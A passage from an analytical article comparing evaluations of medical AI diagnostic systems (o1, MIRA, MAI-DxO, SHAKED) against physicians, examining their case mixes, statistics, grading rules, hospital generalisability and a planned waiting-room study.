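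This may be partly because the later notes contain other doctors' conclusions. An admission note usually names the diagnosis the team suspects, so anyone reading it can agree with that diagnosis. The triage scores are therefore the most informative, although the nurse's triage entry also included a presumptive diagnosis.

The internists, who had the full notes, scored 76% and 68% at admission. The physicians in Microsoft's simulation had to request each finding and scored 46.8%. The two tasks differ in other ways, but the gap is consistent with the idea that working through a chat window caused some of the physicians' errors in Microsoft's simulation.

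Brodeur and colleagues also had a better reference diagnosis than a discharge summary alone. Two internists independently read each patient's entire record, including follow-up visits, and settled disagreements in person. If a patient left hospital with one diagnosis and a clinic corrected it a month later, they could use the correction. (The same two internists then graded the lists.)

The study is small, though. At triage in the *Science* version, o1 was right for 51 of the 76 patients, and the better of the two physicians was right for 42. Chance could plausibly explain a lead of nine patients. Two physicians are also too few to represent the profession, and neither was an emergency specialist. Brodeur and colleagues call the emergency experiment a proof of concept, because emergency decisions are often more about how urgent a case is, where the patient should go and what to do right away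 than about the exact diagnosis.

The work is not fully independent of Microsoft either. Eric Horvitz, who co-wrote the MAI-DxO preprint, is also an author here.

### MIRA in a simulated record system

*Towards autonomous medical artificial intelligence agents* (Ferber, Kather and colleagues, *Nature*, 2026) describes MIRA (Medical Intelligence for Reasoning and Action), which had to gather its own information, like MAI-DxO. MIRA works in a closed-off copy of the kind of electronic record system that hospitals use. It questions a simulated patient, looks up examination findings, orders blood tests and scans, and finishes by prescribing treatment and admitting the patient.

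The researchers tested MIRA on 574 cases from MIMIC-IV, the Beth Israel database that Microsoft also used. It reached the recorded diagnosis in 88.9% of them, according to The Decoder's *AI systems rival doctors in new Nature studies*. Every case had one of eight diagnoses: appendicitis (148 cases), an inflamed gallbladder (129), a blood clot in the lungs (90), diverticulitis (54), pancreatitis (52), urinary tract infection (49), pneumonia (29) or pancreatic cancer (23).

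The overall score depends heavily on this mix of diseases. The Decoder reports that MIRA identified 98.6% of the appendicitis cases but 72.4% of the pneumonia cases. If the set had contained 148 pneumonia cases and 29 appendicitis cases instead, with the same accuracy on each disease, the overall score would have dropped to about 83%.

For a direct comparison, physicians worked through 311 of the cases in the same system. MIRA scored 87.8%, four board-certified specialists scored 78.1%, and a mixed group of residents and specialists scored 71.1%. Kather and colleagues also report how often MIRA and the four specialists disagreed, which, together with the overall scores, gives the full breakdown:

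| | Specialists right | Specialists wrong |
|---|---|---|
| MIRA right | 225 | 48 |
| MIRA wrong | 18 | 20 |

A split as uneven as 48 to 18 would occur by chance about 0.03% of the time, so chance is unlikely to explain MIRA's lead over these physicians on these cases.

The table also suggests that a physician might add to such a system, since the specialists solved 18 of the 38 cases that MIRA missed. If their errors had been unrelated to MIRA's, they would have solved about 30, so the two tended to fail on the same cases. Still, either MIRA or the specialists, or both, were right in 291 of the 311 cases (94%).

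### How MIRA's simulation differed from Microsoft's

When MIRA or a physician ordered a test the hospital had not done on the patient, the system returned "N/A" or a message that the test was unavailable. Nori and colleagues had tried something similar and dropped it, because a missing result suggests that whoever ordered the test is considering the wrong diagnosis. MIRA and the physicians got the same hints, which could be strong because there were so few possible diagnoses. But nobody in this study received an invented result that happened to confirm the right answer.

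Kather and colleagues also supplied only the earliest result for each type of test, to keep the information close to the patient's condition on arrival. This removes repeat scans from later in the stay, but it wouldn't remove a scan first done on the third day.

Their check for leaks was larger than Microsoft's and used hospital records. They read all 933 conversations between the simulated patient and either MIRA or a physician, and the patient never revealed the diagnosis too early. In 31 conversations, the patient mentioned medical investigations from before the visit, as a real patient might. A language model can evidently play a patient from these records without giving away the diagnosis. This is mildly reassuring about Microsoft's Gatekeeper, although the Gatekeeper has more to withhold because it also provides test results.

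Unlike GPT-5, which overspent when it worked alone on the NEJM cases, MIRA ordered about half as many blood tests as the hospital had run, though more than the four specialists ordered. In the median case, the specialists requested as many scans outside the record as the record contained, while MIRA requested none outside it.

The referee reports that *Nature* published with Kather and colleagues' paper contain some of the strongest criticism of the study. The referees reviewed a first version that compared MIRA with four residents and two subspecialists, none certified in emergency medicine. The researchers later added the four board-certified physicians. But according to *Toward a test of medical AI superintelligence*, a 2026 comment in *Nature Medicine*, the ten physicians in the final study came from internal medicine, radiology and the treatment of cancer and blood disorders. They also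 worked in Germany, where emergency departments run differently from those in Boston.

The referees also objected to the cases. All the patients had been ill enough to be admitted, each had a single main diagnosis, and one referee complained that the researchers had left out patients with ambiguous diagnoses. In the published supplement, Kather and colleagues say they removed "a very small number of encounters" where core evidence was missing, such as scans from another hospital. They did this so that MIRA and the physicians faced solvable cases, although an emergency department can't exclude patients.

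The Decoder reports that MIRA missed no patients who needed hospital care. This result means little without the number of patients MIRA would have admitted unnecessarily, because a system that admitted everyone would also miss none. The researchers also reported that a "small but non-zero" share of patients got recommendations that departed from best practice.

### Why the three percentages cannot be ranked

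The scores of MIRA (88.9%), MAI-DxO (80.3%) and o1 (67.1%) come from different tests, so they can't be used to rank the systems.

| | MAI-DxO | o1 | MIRA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cases | 325, mix of diagnoses unpublished | 76, picked at random | 574, eight diagnoses |
| Source of information | Questions and test orders | A fixed chart | Questions and test orders |
| Answer | One final diagnosis | Up to five diagnoses | One final diagnosis |
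| Grader | Language model | Two physicians | Language model |
| AI accuracy | 80.3% | 67.1% at triage | 88.9% |
| Physicians' accuracy | 46.8% | 55.3% and 50.0% at triage | 78.1% on 311 cases |

Whether an AI passes on the invented 74-year-old man with an infected bile duct would depend on the study's rules. If it ranks an inflamed gallbladder first and an infected bile duct second, it passes under Brodeur and colleagues' rules because the right diagnosis is on its list. It fails under Microsoft's rules because it has to commit to one diagnosis and would choose the inflamed gallbladder. MIRA's test would not include this case, since bile duct infection is not one of its eight diagnoses.

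o1 also had much less information at triage, only a nurse's note and some vital signs. MAI-DxO could request a scan, and might even receive one from later in the hospital stay. o1's score of 67.1% at triage could well be more impressive than MAI-DxO's 80.3% after a full investigation.

Comparing each system's lead over physicians seems fairer, because a hard test should lower both the system's and the physicians' scores. MAI-DxO has the largest lead, at 33.5 points, compared with 12 and 17 for o1 and 10 for MIRA. But the physicians also differed between studies. Microsoft's were mostly generalists, Brodeur and colleagues' were senior internists working with familiar kinds of notes, and MIRA's were specialists.

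MIRA's physicians may have had another advantage over an AI that starts each case afresh, because they could learn from earlier cases. If the four specialists shared the 311 cases equally, each saw nearly 80, and after the first 20 or so would probably notice the same few diseases coming up again. Appendicitis would then be an easy guess for a patient with pain in the lower right abdomen.

MIRA also ran on older models, GPT-4o and o1-preview, which both came out well before the GPT-5 behind Microsoft's main results on the NEJM cases. A newer model might raise MIRA's score but make MIRA's custom-built software matter less. The Decoder reports that this happened with Google's AMIE when researchers tested it on managing patients over several visits. AMIE's specialized setup greatly improved results with an older Gemini model but gave almost no advantage with a newer one.

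The same may be true of MAI-DxO's panel. Begeek's *DxO* (2026), a French news report, states without giving figures that performance depends strongly on the underlying model and that the system's gains are limited in emergencies. If "gains" means the improvement over the underlying model alone, the panel added little to the 80.3%, probably less than the 4.3 points it added on the NEJM cases. That would fit the chart study, in which o1 outscored both physicians with only a standard prompt.

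The only way to rank the systems is to run them on the same cases under the same rules. This is now possible for at least two of them, MIRA and Microsoft's MAI-DxO, because the code for both is public and approved researchers can use the databases their cases come from. Someone could run MIRA on the 325 emergency cases, or MAI-DxO on MIRA's 574, using the same underlying model for both systems.

### Three studies from one hospital

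The three studies support one another to some extent, because different teams tested different systems in different ways and the AI did better each time. A quirk of Microsoft's simulation, such as the invented test results, is therefore unlikely to explain all of MAI-DxO's lead.

These studies don't show that the result would hold at other hospitals, because all the patients came from Beth Israel. If its doctors write unusually thorough notes, the AI had better information than usual in all three studies. A small rural hospital might have shorter notes, fewer scans and patients with different diseases.

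Adding more cases from the same hospital does little to solve this. When results vary between hospitals, the uncertainty in an estimate of the AI's average lead is roughly:

standard error = √(hospital variation² ÷ number of hospitals + sampling error²)

Measured on 325 cases from one hospital, a lead like MAI-DxO's has a sampling error of about 3.5 points. If the AI's lead also varied between hospitals with a standard deviation of 8 points, a hypothetical figure, the standard error for its average lead across hospitals would be 8.7 points. Using 3,250 cases from the same hospital would reduce that only to 8.1, while spreading the original 325 cases over five hospitals would reduce it to 5.0. The real variation between hospitals can't be estimated from one hospital.

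Microsoft's cases and MIRA's come from the same hospital and the same database. Some patients could be in both sets, which researchers with access could check by comparing patient numbers. In both studies, the models may also have seen the records during training. MIRA's developers said they could not rule this out, and The Decoder points out that the measured accuracy would then be more of an upper limit than a realistic estimate.

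Of the three studies, the chart study probably has the lowest risk that its notes were in a model's training data. Brodeur and colleagues took the notes directly from the hospital's record system, so they were less likely to enter the training data through a shared database.

Repeating any of these studies at a hospital in another city would now be more informative than a fourth study at Beth Israel. Ideally, the patients would include some who were sent home, because Brodeur and colleagues also studied only admitted patients.

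### SHAKED in a working emergency department

An accurate tool helps patients only if doctors use it and take its good advice, which they may not do even in quiet test conditions. *Toward a test of medical AI superintelligence* lists a 2024 randomized trial in which 50 physicians worked through written cases with or without GPT-4. Physicians scored 74% without GPT-4 and 76% with it, while GPT-4 alone scored 92%.

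*Doctors Stop Using ED AI As Shifts Progress* (Yesil, 2026) describes a four-week evaluation of SHAKED, an AI system that runs on several language models and advises doctors during their shifts. The study followed 1,138 patients in two parallel units of a large referral hospital's emergency department. Doctors had access to SHAKED in one unit and worked as usual in the other.

Expert reviewers rated 99 of 100 sampled SHAKED outputs as clinically appropriate, and the researchers found no adverse events. Patients stayed an average of 4.9 hours in each unit. Consultations took 9.4 minutes less in the unit with SHAKED, but a difference that large would occur by chance about 8% of the time if the tool had no effect.

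Use of SHAKED fell from 68% to 30% over the study. It also fell within shifts: each additional hour that a doctor had been working cut the odds of opening it by 28%. To see what this means, suppose a doctor opens the tool for 60% of patients at the start of a shift, which is odds of 1.5 to 1. After four hours, the odds are 1.5 × 0.72⁴, or 0.40, and the doctor opens it for 29% of patients. After eight hours, the figure is about 10%. (The study's margin of error would allow anything from 3% to 25%.)

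Yesil blames tiredness for the decline, which is plausible, but doctors late in a shift may also have a fuller waiting room, or be finishing with patients whose diagnosis is already clear. Hours on shift also can't explain why use more than halved over the four weeks, unless the shifts got longer. Perhaps the novelty wore off, or the doctors learned which patients the tool was useful for. The odds of their using it were about three times as high for radiology consultations, so they hadn't simply given up on it.

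The safety results are encouraging, but the samples are small. One inappropriate output in a sample of 100 is compatible with a true rate as high as about 5%. If half the patients were in the unit with SHAKED and doctors used it for half of those, it was used for about 285 people. Finding no adverse events in 285 people doesn't rule out harm in one patient in a hundred. Detecting rare but serious mistakes would require a larger trial.

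The comparison between units also has a weakness if patients were not assigned to them at random. Syfrah (2025) reproduces a registry entry for a study at Rambam Health Care Campus in Haifa, Israel. The entry does not name SHAKED, but it describes a very similar evaluation, with two wings of one emergency department and length of stay as the main outcome. If it is the same project, the study was observational, and differences in staffing or patients between the wings could have hidden a benefit or produced a false one.

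That entry covers any adult who comes to the department, with no exclusions, and a stay ends when the patient goes home or moves to a ward. It would therefore include the people with minor complaints who are missing from Microsoft's emergency set.

### What a simulation cannot measure

In Microsoft's simulation, the researchers ran MAI-DxO on every case, but in a hospital, the benefit depends on how often doctors use the tool. If a system raised the share of correct diagnoses by 10 percentage points when doctors consulted it, and they consulted it for 30% of their patients, the average improvement across all patients would be 3 points. The improvement would be larger if doctors saved the tool for cases where they were stuck, and smaller if they stopped using it late at night, when their judgment was worst.

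A live trial also includes delays that a model of diagnosis alone would leave out, such as waits for a free bed, laboratory results or a consultant. Reaching the correct diagnosis ten minutes earlier doesn't shorten a patient's stay if the patient then waits three hours for a bed. This might be why the two units had the same average stay. SHAKED may also have improved care in ways that length of stay doesn't reflect, such as by matching treatment better to the illness.

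The SHAKED results don't contradict the simulations, because Yesil doesn't report diagnostic accuracy for the two units. SHAKED may or may not have made the doctors more accurate. A rating of "clinically appropriate" is also easier to get than a match with a reference diagnosis. For example, advice to order an ECG for chest pain is appropriate whatever the cause turns out to be.

MAI-DxO might avoid some of SHAKED's difficulties if patients used it themselves while they waited. But the doctor would still have to decide whether to trust the result, and might skip that step late in a shift, when use of SHAKED also lapsed.

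### The planned study at Beth Israel

Microsoft plans a study in the Beth Israel waiting room in which patients will talk to MAI-DxO themselves and researchers will compare its assessments with the physicians'.

If the physicians don't see MAI-DxO's assessments, the study should carry little risk for patients, because a wrong suggestion wouldn't affect their care. Hiding the assessments would also make the comparison fairer, because the physicians couldn't borrow the system's ideas. But the study could not show whether MAI-DxO changes what doctors do or makes patients better off. Testing that would require a later trial in which some doctors get its advice and others don't.

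In a waiting-room study, unlike in the 325 cases, patients would describe their symptoms in their own words. Many of them would have nothing seriously wrong, so researchers could count false alarms.

They would need many patients to measure this precisely. In the earlier example of 1,000 people with chest pain, 100 had a dangerous cause. If MAI-DxO recognized 90 of those, the 95% interval would be about 84% to 96%, which is precise enough to be useful. In a study of 100 people, only about ten would have a dangerous cause, and if MAI-DxO recognized nine of them, the interval would be 60% to 98%.

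Choosing which patients take part would also be difficult. Someone who is unconscious, confused or struggling to breathe can't hold a conversation with a computer, and may not be able to agree to join a study. A missed diagnosis is most dangerous for these patients, but if the study leaves them out, its results won't apply to them.

Tests would also be a problem. In the simulation, MAI-DxO gets a result for any test it orders, but in a real department it wouldn't get a result for a scan that the physicians decide not to do, and extra scans would be hard to justify just for the comparison. The study may therefore test how well the system questions patients and judges urgency more than how well it orders tests step by step, which is what it was designed to do.

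The researchers will also need a fair way to decide who was right when MAI-DxO and a physician disagree. Patients who go home may have no later tests to settle it. Brodeur and colleagues' method of reading the whole record, including follow-up visits, would be a good model, provided the reviewers didn't know which assessment came from the AI. Phoning patients a few weeks later could identify those who had gone to a different hospital.

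The study was still only a plan in late October 2026. EconoTimes reported on 24 October, two days after the *Science* paper came out, that Microsoft had not given a start date.
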